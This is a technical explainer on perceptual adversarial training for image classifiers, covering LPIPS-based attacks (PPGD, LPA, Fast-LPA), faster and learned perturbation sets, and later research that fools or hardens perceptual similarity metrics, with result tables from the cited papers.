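Training on a perceptual distance uses the same min-max objective as other adversarial training, with a different perturbation set S. The attack is the difficult part, because PGD needs a formula for the steepest step and another for returning to the set, and neither is simple when a neural network defines the set's boundary.

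### Three sets of altered images

Laidlaw and colleagues would ideally train on every altered image that people can't tell from the original. If d*(x, x̃) measures exactly how different two images look to people, and ε* is the largest difference people overlook, this set contains every x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*. Computing d* would require asking people about each pair of images, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with LPIPS and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. They also use a single bound ε for all images, although they note that the real threshold may vary from image to image.

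A third set, wider than both, contains every change that leaves the image's true label intact, whether or not people notice it. For example, it includes adding a bright sticker next to a dog, which is easy to see, because the picture still shows a dog. The perceptual threat model leaves out such patches, and training on it gives no particular reason to expect protection against them.

### Distance between activations

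Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They point out that blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a small ℓ2 distance from the original. They found that distances between the internal activations of networks trained to classify photographs agree more closely with human judgements than ℓ2 distances do.

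Each layer of such a network outputs a list of numbers, called channels, at each position in a grid. Each channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS compares these lists as follows.

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers.
2. At every position, rescale the list of channel values so that its ℓ2 length is 1.
3. Divide all the values in layer l by √(w_l × h_l), where w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid.
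4. Join the results from all L layers into one long vector, φ(x).
5. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two vectors.

If ĝ_l(x) stands for the rescaled activations of layer l, the definition is

φ(x) = ( ĝ_1(x)/√(w_1h_1), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_Lh_L) )

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

Suppose a layer has two channels and a 2 × 2 grid, and an alteration changes one position's activations from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), whose squared distance is 0.08. Dividing by the four positions gives a contribution of 0.02 to d². If the activations had instead doubled to (6, 8), the contribution would be zero, because rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) again and preserves only the balance between channels. The division in step 3 keeps the large grids of the early layers from outweighing the small grids of the later ones.

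Laidlaw and colleagues use this version. Zhang and colleagues omit the square root and can also apply per-channel weights fitted to human judgements, so values from the two versions aren't comparable.

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the activations of the first five layers. A bound of 0.5 means that d² is at most 0.25, or 0.05 per layer if the change is spread evenly. That is enough to turn the list of channel values at every position by about 13 degrees. These activations are never negative, so two lists can be at most 90 degrees apart, and the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.2.

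### Perceptual PGD

The attacker tries to maximise the loss while keeping d(x, x̃) at or below ε. Laidlaw and colleagues define this loss as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Their first attack, PPGD, follows the same two steps as PGD but approximates both.

For a small change δ, the activations shift by roughly Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how fast each entry of φ changes with each pixel value. The steepest step of LPIPS length η therefore solves

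maximise ∇L · δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

and the solution is

δ = c (JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

where the constant c makes ‖Jδ‖₂ equal to η. The inverse matrix favours changes that raise the loss without moving the activations much. Suppose an image had only two values, with a gradient of (1, 1), and a unit change cost 2 units of distance in the first value and 1 in the second. The best step of length 1 is about (0.22, 0.89), four times as far in the cheaper value, and it raises the loss by 1.12. A step of the same length along the plain gradient would raise it by 0.89.

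For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, which makes it too large to invert. PPGD instead solves JᵀJδ = ∇L iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the products of JᵀJ with trial vectors. To multiply a vector by J, the attack moves the image slightly in the vector's direction and measures how φ changes. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations.

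If the step ends outside the bound, PPGD has to bring the image back. The set isn't convex, so an image halfway between two permitted images may be outside the bound, and no formula gives the nearest permitted image. One approximate method, based on Newton's method, divides the excess distance d − ε by the slope of d and moves slightly further than that down the slope. Two or three repetitions are usually enough. Another method searches along the straight line back to the original image. The choice makes a large difference to measured accuracy, which for one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier was 45.2% under PPGD with the straight-line search and 28.7% with the Newton-based method.

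### The Lagrangian attack and its cheaper version

LPA, the second attack, replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

maximise over x̃: L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound, so it doesn't limit how the attack raises the loss there. Outside the bound, the penalty is λ times the excess distance. If moving outwards raises the loss by 5 per unit of distance, λ = 1 is too small to stop the attack, while λ = 10 moves the image back towards the bound. A very large λ can waste steps, because the penalty then outweighs the loss whenever the image is outside the bound.

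The right λ differs from image to image, so LPA searches for it. It starts with λ at 0.01 and runs a round of gradient steps. If the image ends outside the bound, LPA multiplies λ by ten before the next round. If the image is still outside after five rounds, LPA projects it back within the bound.

LPA is a much stronger attack than PPGD. One perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier was 29.2% accurate under PPGD but 2.4% accurate under LPA. A plausible reason is that LPA can leave the set and re-enter it somewhere else, whereas PPGD returns to it after every step.

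Five rounds of ten steps take more than 100 forward passes through the network and more than 50 backward passes, which is too slow for training. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with Fast-LPA, which raises λ during a single round:

```
Inputs: model f, image x, label y, bound ε, number of steps T

x̃ ← x plus a little random noise
for t = 1 to T:
    λ ← 10^(t/T)
    Δ ← gradient of  L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)
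    Δ ← Δ rescaled to ℓ2 length 1
    η ← ε · 0.1^(t/T)
    m ← d(x̃, x̃ + hΔ) / h       (distance per unit of movement)
    x̃ ← x̃ + (η/m) · Δ
return x̃
```

The number h is small, and dividing by m gives each step an LPIPS length of about η. With ten steps, Fast-LPA needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for PGD.

Fast-LPA has no projection step, so the final image may lie outside the bound. With ε = 0.5 and ten steps, the step lengths add up to about 1.7, and only the penalty keeps the image from moving that far. This makes the attack unsuitable for testing, because a test result at ε = 0.5 should count only errors on images within 0.5 of the original.

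In training, an image slightly past the bound usually still shows the same object, so its label remains correct and the model learns from a somewhat larger set. But the overshoot substantially affects the results. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection at the same bound on CIFAR-10, accuracy under StAdv fell from 46.4% to 17.9% and union accuracy over four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at a bound of 0.4 gave similar results to training with projection at 0.5, so without projection the stated bound understates the size of the set the model trains on.

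### The training objective

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) minimises

min over θ of E [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(f(x̃), y) ]

with Fast-LPA approximating the inner maximum. Because LPIPS needs a network of its own, Laidlaw and colleagues train two versions. In externally bounded PAT, a separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, measures the distance. They use AlexNet for this. In self-bounded PAT, the classifier's own activations measure it. That saves running a second network, but the perturbation set changes whenever training updates the classifier, and at the start the distance comes from a network that has learned nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this acceptable because even an untrained network's LPIPS distance tracks human judgements better than ℓ2 does.

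They also attack only the training images that the model already classifies correctly. This speeds up training and keeps clean accuracy higher, but makes the model somewhat less robust. When they attacked every image, the self-bounded CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5% and its union accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.8%.

### Why one bound might cover many attacks

An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the one-pixel shift of a half-black, half-white image would also let an attacker change every value by 45 on the 0–255 scale. The shift should matter much less in LPIPS, because it changes activations mainly near the boundary between black and white.

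Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in real attacks. They generated ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples on ImageNet-100 and measured each one's distance from the original image. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances varied greatly between attack types, while the LPIPS distances were similar. A single moderate LPIPS bound can therefore cover most of these attacks, whereas an ℓp ball that covered them would be too large to train on.

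On CIFAR-10, the average test attack lay 1.13 from its original when distance was measured with AlexNet, 13% beyond the bound of 1 that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training. Measured with a self-bounded PAT model, the average distance was 0.88, 76% beyond the training bound of 0.5. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that PAT's training set contains much of what is later used to test it, but this is only partly true on CIFAR-10. The limit of the training set is inexact, however, because Fast-LPA can overshoot the bound.

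Even when an attack lies inside the set, that doesn't fully explain PAT's robustness to it. Adversarial training guarantees robustness across the set only if the worst-case loss over the set is low, which PAT doesn't achieve. The AlexNet-bounded CIFAR-10 model, trained with a bound of 1, keeps only 9.8% accuracy under LPA at a bound of 0.5. It does much better against StAdv and ReColorAdv, possibly because those attacks search small parts of the set and miss the worst images in it.

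### PAT against single-attack training

Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with their ResNet-50s trained on one attack at a time, using the same test attacks and sizes as before. PPGD and LPA use AlexNet to measure the distance.

| Trained on | Clean | PPGD | LPA | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
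| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| PAT, self-bounded, ε = 0.5 | 82.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet, ε = 0.7 | 80.0 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 71.5 | 16.7 |
| PAT, AlexNet, ε = 1 | 71.6 | 26.6 | 9.8 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Laidlaw and colleagues.*

PAT reaches 27.8% union accuracy without training on any of the four attacks, compared with 4.0% for the best model in this table trained on a single attack. But the AlexNet-bounded model with ε = 1 is 20 points less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained model under ℓ∞ attacks and 15 points less accurate on clean images.

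Laidlaw and colleagues also report that PAT raises mean accuracy on unseen attacks from about 26% to 49%. This comparison overstates PAT's advantage, because the averages cover different attacks. The average for models trained on a single attack includes LPA, under which they all score close to zero. PAT's average excludes LPA, since PAT trains on a version of it. The ℓ2-trained model averages 33.6% and the AlexNet-bounded PAT model 53.6% on ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv, which neither model trained on. Nearly all of this 20-point gain comes from StAdv. The PAT model does 14 points better on ReColorAdv and 11 points worse on ℓ∞.

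Raising AlexNet's bound from 0.7 to 1 nearly doubles accuracy under StAdv but lowers it under the other three attacks and on clean images.

PAT also beats some specialists at their own attack. A model trained on StAdv has 53.9% accuracy under StAdv, while the AlexNet-bounded PAT model has 64.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that the specialist had trained on changes that were too small, so they doubled its bound, and its accuracy at the original attack size rose to 76.1%. ReColorAdv showed the same pattern, and its specialist's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 81.2%. Training on larger changes seems to help on new images even when the type of attack stays the same.

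The costs were much lower on ImageNet-100.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

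*Accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, from Laidlaw and colleagues. The ℓ∞ radius is 4/255.*

Here the AlexNet-bounded model is within a point of the ℓ2-trained one on clean images and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, and does considerably better under StAdv and ReColorAdv. With the mean corrected as before, this time to leave out ℓ2, the ℓ2-trained model averages 39.2% over the other four attacks, the AlexNet-bounded model 45.6% and the self-bounded one 48.6%. The gain is therefore six to nine points, not the roughly 15 that Laidlaw and colleagues report.

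### Perturbing the activations directly

Training with PAT on ImageNet-100 took about five days on four GPUs. Much of the computation goes into finding images whose activations differ from the original's by a permitted amount. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, alter the activations directly instead of searching for such images.

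Suppose a single layer of the classifier defines the distance. The classifier then consists of φ, which computes that layer's activations, followed by the remaining layers h. The exact attack looks for a change δ to the image:

max over δ of L(h(φ(x + δ)), y) subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

The relaxed attack looks for a change a to the activations:

max over a of L(h(φ(x) + a), y) subject to ‖a‖₂ ≤ ε

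The relaxed method drops the requirement that some real image produce the altered activations. The allowed changes then form an ordinary ℓ2 ball, and projecting onto it takes little compute. The relaxed attack can make every change the exact attack could, plus others that no image could cause, so its worst case is at least as bad. With several layers, the method adds a limited change at each one. Kireev and colleagues call it relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) and use only one attack step.

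On CIFAR-10, training took 1.3 hours with one-step ℓp adversarial training, 1.8 hours with RLAT and 9.4 hours with PAT. RLAT was also more robust to LPA than PAT was, but Kireev and colleagues had tuned all the models for random corruptions, which favours much smaller bounds than Laidlaw and colleagues use. Kireev and colleagues weren't trying to resist unseen worst-case attacks, so RLAT's speed doesn't yet show that it can replace PAT for that purpose.

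Laidlaw and colleagues found that PAT loses less accuracy than ℓ2 training when random corruptions such as blur or snow degrade the images. Their measure subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it doesn't count PAT's lower accuracy on those images. Kireev and colleagues compared plain accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and measured 80.6% for PAT, 83.4% for ℓ2 training and 84.1% for RLAT. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, PAT's accuracy was 45.2%, below the 47.5% of an ordinary model, although PAT used a larger network there.

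Another way to save time is to train on fewer images. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) applies PAT to a subset chosen to represent the full training data. This at least halves the training time and gives competitive accuracy on clean images and under unseen attacks.

### Learning the set from examples

LPIPS describes visible difference in general. If developers have examples of the changes they are worried about, they can instead learn a perturbation set from those, as Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose. Their method needs pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. A generator g then learns to turn an image x and a short list of numbers z into an altered version of x. The perturbation set is

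S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The attacker searches over the generator's input, z, where the set is an ℓ2 ball, so standard ℓ2 PGD works again. The generator turns each point in the ball into a realistic alteration.

A learned set could easily leave out real changes, so Wong and Kolter impose two requirements. The set should contain a close approximation of every real altered image, which matters for worst-case training. Random samples from it should also resemble real alterations with high probability, which matters for ordinary data augmentation.

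Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network takes both images in a pair and summarises the alteration as z. The generator learns to rebuild the altered image from the original and z, while a penalty keeps z close to what another network predicts from the original alone. Wong and Kolter prove that if the rebuilding error and the penalty are both small, the set meets both requirements for those pairs. They can also measure the approximation error on new pairs.

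They first learned a set from 12 kinds of heavy corruption on CIFAR-10, holding out three others for testing. The last two columns below give accuracy when an attacker picks the worst z within a radius of 3.9 or 10.2. Half of the real corruptions lie within the smaller radius and three quarters within the larger.

| Trained on | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
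|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| ℓ2 ball | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, from Wong and Kolter.*

Random sampling from the learned set and adversarial training within it both gave higher accuracy than training directly on the corrupted images, even on clean images. Adversarial training was barely more accurate than random sampling under ordinary corruption, but 12 points more accurate at the larger radius. In a second experiment, Wong and Kolter learned a set from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in a scene. Worst-case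 accuracy at the largest radius rose from 27.1% to 35.4%, while accuracy under real lighting fell from 45.2% to 41.7%.

The worst-case columns depend on the same generator that supplied the training images. If it can't produce some real corruption, neither training nor the test will include it. The need for pairs is a more basic limit, because nobody can collect examples of an attack that no one has thought of. The three new corruptions were a mild test of this limit, since each came from a family (weather, blur or digital effects) already in the training data.

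### Searching inside an image generator

A generator trained on ordinary photographs needs no pairs. It turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, and nearby codes give similar images. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) sets out the difference between attacking pixels and attacking codes:

pixels: max over ‖δ‖ₚ < ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

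codes: max over ‖v‖ₚ < η of L(f(G(z + v)), y)

The images that G can produce form its manifold. Moving along the manifold changes features such as shape or pose, while adding pixel noise usually moves an image off it.

This suggests that training only on changes to latent codes would leave a model open to noise, and *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) confirms it. Training on latent changes improved accuracy on clean images and robustness to latent attacks, but ℓp attacks still broke the model. A set of large, realistic changes can therefore leave out the faint noise used in early adversarial training. Training on both latent and ℓp changes gave about as much ℓp robustness as standard adversarial training, with better accuracy on clean images.

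The quality of the generator also limits what the model can learn. Kireev and colleagues note that this limit had kept an earlier method of this kind from scaling beyond simple image datasets. Later methods use StyleGAN, which can produce detailed, realistic images. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) uses it to make low-, mid- and high-level changes to training images, on the argument that varied and realistic changes carry over better to attacks outside the training set.

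The newest example, *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), defends face recognition systems against attacks that alter a face's apparent age, expression or pose while keeping the person recognisable. These changes are often visible, so they belong to the wider set of changes that preserve the correct answer. The paper's attack, BoundStyle, finds the latent code of a photograph and then searches within an ℓ2 ball around it for a face that the system no longer matches to the same person. BoundStyle is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack, which makes it practical for training.

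StyleAT fine-tunes a face-recognition network on clean photographs, BoundStyle edits, and BoundStyle edits with ℓ∞ noise added by PGD. It raised robust accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 28.6%, compared with at most 6.0% for defences not designed for such attacks. It also raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in its training, by up to 46.3%.

Shapira and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the defence generalises to unknown semantic attacks. But they also found that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible noise to its visible edits, and that filters such as JPEG compression, which mostly remove noise, greatly reduce its success. StyleAT trains on similar noise, so some of the gain may come from ordinary ℓ∞ training rather than from learning about faces.

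### Sets that follow the data

Two recent proposals derive the permitted changes from the training data without a trained generator or a perceptual network. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no change within a certain radius alters the most common answer. Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction, so the permitted changes form a ball. This version adds more noise in the directions in which an image's nearest neighbours in the data vary most, such as the size of a lesion in a set of X-rays, so the permitted changes form an ellipsoid that is longest in those directions.

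Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, aim directly at the set of changes that preserve the label. Moving from a photograph of a dog towards one of a cat will eventually change what the picture shows, so they call that direction unsafe. Their measure, projected displacement, is the furthest a change δ goes in any unsafe direction, relative to the distance to the other image:

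threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(0, δ · u) / (½ ‖x_u − x‖₂)

Here x_u is a training image from another class and u is the direction from x to x_u, scaled to length 1. Suppose the cat photograph is at a distance of 40 from the dog photograph. A change that moves the dog 10 towards the cat has a threat of 10/20 = 0.5, and one that moves it 20, or halfway, has a threat of 1. A change at right angles to every unsafe direction has a threat of zero, whatever its size. The measure therefore gives low values to much of the blur and noise that lies far outside any usual ℓp ball but leaves the object recognisable.

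The set of changes below a given threat is convex, and dividing a change δ by its threat and multiplying by ε brings it back to the boundary in one step. PGD-style attacks therefore work almost unchanged, without PPGD's approximations. Muthukumar and colleagues used this to adapt AutoAttack and test existing robust classifiers.

However, an attack could be designed to exploit gaps in this set. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 images from each of the other 999 classes, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so at least 100,578 independent directions are at right angles to all the unsafe ones. An attacker could make changes in those directions as large as the pixel range allows, and the measured threat would still be zero. Muthukumar and colleagues checked that the measure separates common corruptions from differences between real photographs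 of different classes, but neither kind of change was designed to exploit these gaps.

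## How well does a learned distance match what people see?

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) covers imperceptible attacks only as far as LPIPS matches human perception. LPIPS did well when Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with the judgements of online workers, but later researchers found that attacks aimed at LPIPS can make it badly wrong.

### The human study

Workers saw each ImageNet-100 photograph and its altered version for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then said whether the two were the same. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. When the two images were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

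| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| ℓ2 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| StAdv | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| ReColorAdv | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14 | 27 | 45 |

*Percentage of altered images that workers called different from the original, from Laidlaw and colleagues.*

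They then compared these percentages with the average LPIPS distance for each attack. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used activations from AlexNet and almost as high with an ordinary ResNet-50. Even an untrained network gave a stronger correlation than ℓ2 distance.

Some of that correlation is expected, because almost any distance grows when an attack gets stronger. The comparison with ℓ2 is more informative because it suggests that LPIPS is better at measuring different types of attack on one scale. But the correlation is between averages, while PAT applies its bound to each image separately. An attack with a moderate average could include some obvious changes and others that nobody can see. The viewing conditions also made changes hard to spot, and people who could study two images side by side would probably notice more.

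Attacks with the same LPIPS bound can also differ in how visible their changes are. At a bound of 0.5, workers noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. LPA may be better at finding visible changes that LPIPS underrates, or PPGD may stop further inside the bound. We can't tell which from the bound alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 classifiers on medium-strength attacks, and workers noticed 42% of ReColorAdv's changes at that strength. For many images, then, PAT's score against ReColorAdv measures robustness to a visible change of colour.

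### Two kinds of error

If LPIPS gives a small distance to images that look very different, PAT trains on visible changes, possibly including some that alter the correct label. The opposite error, a large distance between images that look alike, is more serious for a defence meant to cover every imperceptible attack, because PAT then leaves out changes that people can't see but an attacker can use.

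Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both errors on purpose. To find images that are close in LPIPS but look different, they started from a photograph a and moved it towards an unrelated photograph b:

min over x of ‖x − b‖₂² subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε

They set ε to the LPIPS distance between a photograph a and a slightly noisy copy of a. Over 30 photographs, the result was on average about 16 times as far from a in ℓ2 distance as the noisy copy was, and it often looked very different from a. Its LPIPS distance from a was still no greater than the noisy copy's.

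To find images that look alike but are far apart in LPIPS, they reversed the roles of the two distances:

max over x of d(a, x) subject to ‖a − x‖₂² ≤ ε

The altered images stayed within a small ℓ2 limit, ε, of their originals and still looked very similar to them. Yet when LPIPS used the VGG network, the distance between an altered image and its original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, it was 1.7 times the average.

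Both attacks are possible because LPIPS is much more sensitive to small changes in some directions than in others. Across ten images, Kettunen and colleagues found that squared LPIPS distance grew about 112 million times as fast in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. PAT uses the square root of this kind of distance, which would reduce the ratio to about 10,600, but an attacker can still make large changes in some directions while barely increasing the distance.

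The first attack is harsher than any used in PAT's training because it is designed to make the image look as different as possible, while LPA is designed only to change the classifier's answer. Even at an LPIPS bound of 1, workers called more than half of LPA's images the same as the original. The human study therefore gives some reassurance about images that are close in LPIPS. It provides much less evidence about images that look alike but are far apart in LPIPS, because none of its attacks searched for them.

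### Reversing a comparison

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this second kind of error on a larger scale. They used a dataset in which people saw a reference image and two distorted versions of it, and had to pick the version closer to the reference. They kept the 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed, then altered the version people preferred until the metric ranked the other one closer.

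| Metric | Agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

*Results in percent, from Ghildyal and Liu. The last two columns count only comparisons on which the metric had agreed with people.*

SSIM is an older formula based on brightness, contrast and structure. Like LPIPS, DISTS uses a neural network, but it compares overall measures of texture and structure instead of activations at each position. It agreed with people almost as often as AlexNet's LPIPS and was much harder to reverse with PGD, so a distance can agree well with people without being this fragile. Changing a single pixel still reversed two thirds of DISTS's correct rankings.

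The PGD changes were at most about 4 on the 0–255 scale. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that they were imperceptible but did not run a survey. Workers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 11% of ℓ∞ changes of about that size, although the images were larger and the attack had a different target.

An attack designed only to fool a classifier can also distort LPIPS distances. The German institute appliedAI ran PGD against a VGG-16 classifier and, as a control, gave each image a perturbation made for a different image. The control images had similar noise, but the classifier still labeled them correctly. When LPIPS used VGG-16, distances were generally higher for the attacked images than for the controls. The difference almost disappeared when LPIPS used AlexNet.

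This may be a weakness of self-bounded PAT, which measures distance with the classifier's own activations. A harmful change may reach the bound sooner than harmless noise that is just as visible, so the training set would leave out some of the changes that matter most. Measuring distance with AlexNet instead reduces the problem for PGD but doesn't remove it in general. appliedAI found that Wasserstein attacks, which move brightness between pixels, also affected LPIPS when it used AlexNet or SqueezeNet.

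### Averaging over transformations

Kettunen and colleagues' fix, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation to both images before measuring the distance between them, and averages that distance over many transformations. These include small shifts, flips, changes in scale or brightness, and swaps between colour channels. An attacker must then find a change that works under nearly all the transformations. E-LPIPS also compares more layers of the network and randomly switches off a few activations.

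Under the attack that pulls one photograph towards another, the altered image moved only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, instead of 16. The attack that searches for distant but similar images reached 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, down from 3.1. Kettunen and colleagues designed both attacks to account for the random transformations. E-LPIPS also agreed with people about as often as LPIPS did.

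Still, 0.63 is a large distance for two images that should look alike, although the changes were easier to see than those that fooled LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu later tested E-LPIPS on images that StAdv had warped slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. These images reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG, the network E-LPIPS is based on. After 20 further steps of PGD, the figures were 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. Random transformations therefore helped against some attacks but not against warping made for another network.

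### Adversarial training for the distance

Another fix is to train the distance on attacked images. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) kept AlexNet fixed and retrained only the weights that LPIPS gives to each channel. They trained on forced-choice judgements and attacked one of the distorted images at each step.

R-LPIPS was only modestly more robust than LPIPS. On distortions produced by neural networks, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on one distorted image lowered the agreement score of LPIPS from 83.5% to between 68% and 70%, and that of R-LPIPS from 83.0% to about 75%. On changes of colour, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS in one of the three ℓ∞ tests. A plausible reason for the small gains is that changing the weights can't remove weaknesses in AlexNet's activations.

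Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in PPGD and LPA, then used both attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' PAT classifiers on CIFAR-10. The change lowered the AlexNet-bounded model's accuracy from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. They conclude that PAT is highly vulnerable to attacks limited by a better metric.

That conclusion needs more evidence, because an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5 may allow much larger changes than an LPIPS bound of 0.5. In a separate test, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered ImageNet-100 images so that nearly all had LPIPS values above 0.5, while their R-LPIPS values stayed very small. The researchers judged the altered CIFAR-10 images to be indistinguishable from the originals but did not survey other people.

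The separate test has a similar problem. Its ℓ∞ limit was 0.05, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper describes this as nearly imperceptible, but workers in the earlier study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ changes at 8/255. Some of the high LPIPS values may therefore have been correct.

### A distance with a guarantee

Training against known attacks can't rule out that a stronger one will succeed. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) therefore built a distance with a mathematical limit on how much a small change to an image can alter it. They first attacked DreamSim, a newer metric that combines three large image models and adjusts them to human judgements. On NIGHTS, the forced-choice dataset used to train it, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time. When the attack changed the reference image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, agreement fell to 46.3%. With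 a limit of 2, it fell to 0.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

LipSim trains a new network f to imitate DreamSim. Each layer is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves further than its input. The network's final output has length 1, and the distance between two images is

d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁) · f(x₂)

If an attacker adds δ to x₁, the distance changes by the absolute value of (f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)) · f(x₂). Because f(x₂) has length 1, this is at most the length of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), which is at most ‖δ‖₂. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.1.

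The same reasoning shows when an attack on the reference image x can't reverse a comparison. If x₁ is closer to x than x₀ is, the ranking is safe for every change of ℓ2 length below

R = (d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.20, and the outputs for x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart. The radius is then 0.10/0.5 = 0.2.

In practice, the guaranteed radii are small. One version of LipSim agreed with people 82.9% of the time on unaltered images, but its guaranteed agreement was only 66.4% for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.14 and 23.5% for changes of up to 0.42. Agreement fell much less under actual attacks. Another version agreed with people 85.6% of the time on unaltered images and 72.2% under an ℓ2 attack of size 2. On unaltered images, LipSim's agreement is at least ten points lower than DreamSim's.

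The guarantee also covers only one of the two kinds of error. It stops a small ℓ2 change from producing a large distance, so a perturbation set built on LipSim would contain at least a small ℓ2 ball. It still allows a large, obvious change to produce a small distance, and even a metric that gave every pair a distance of zero would satisfy it.

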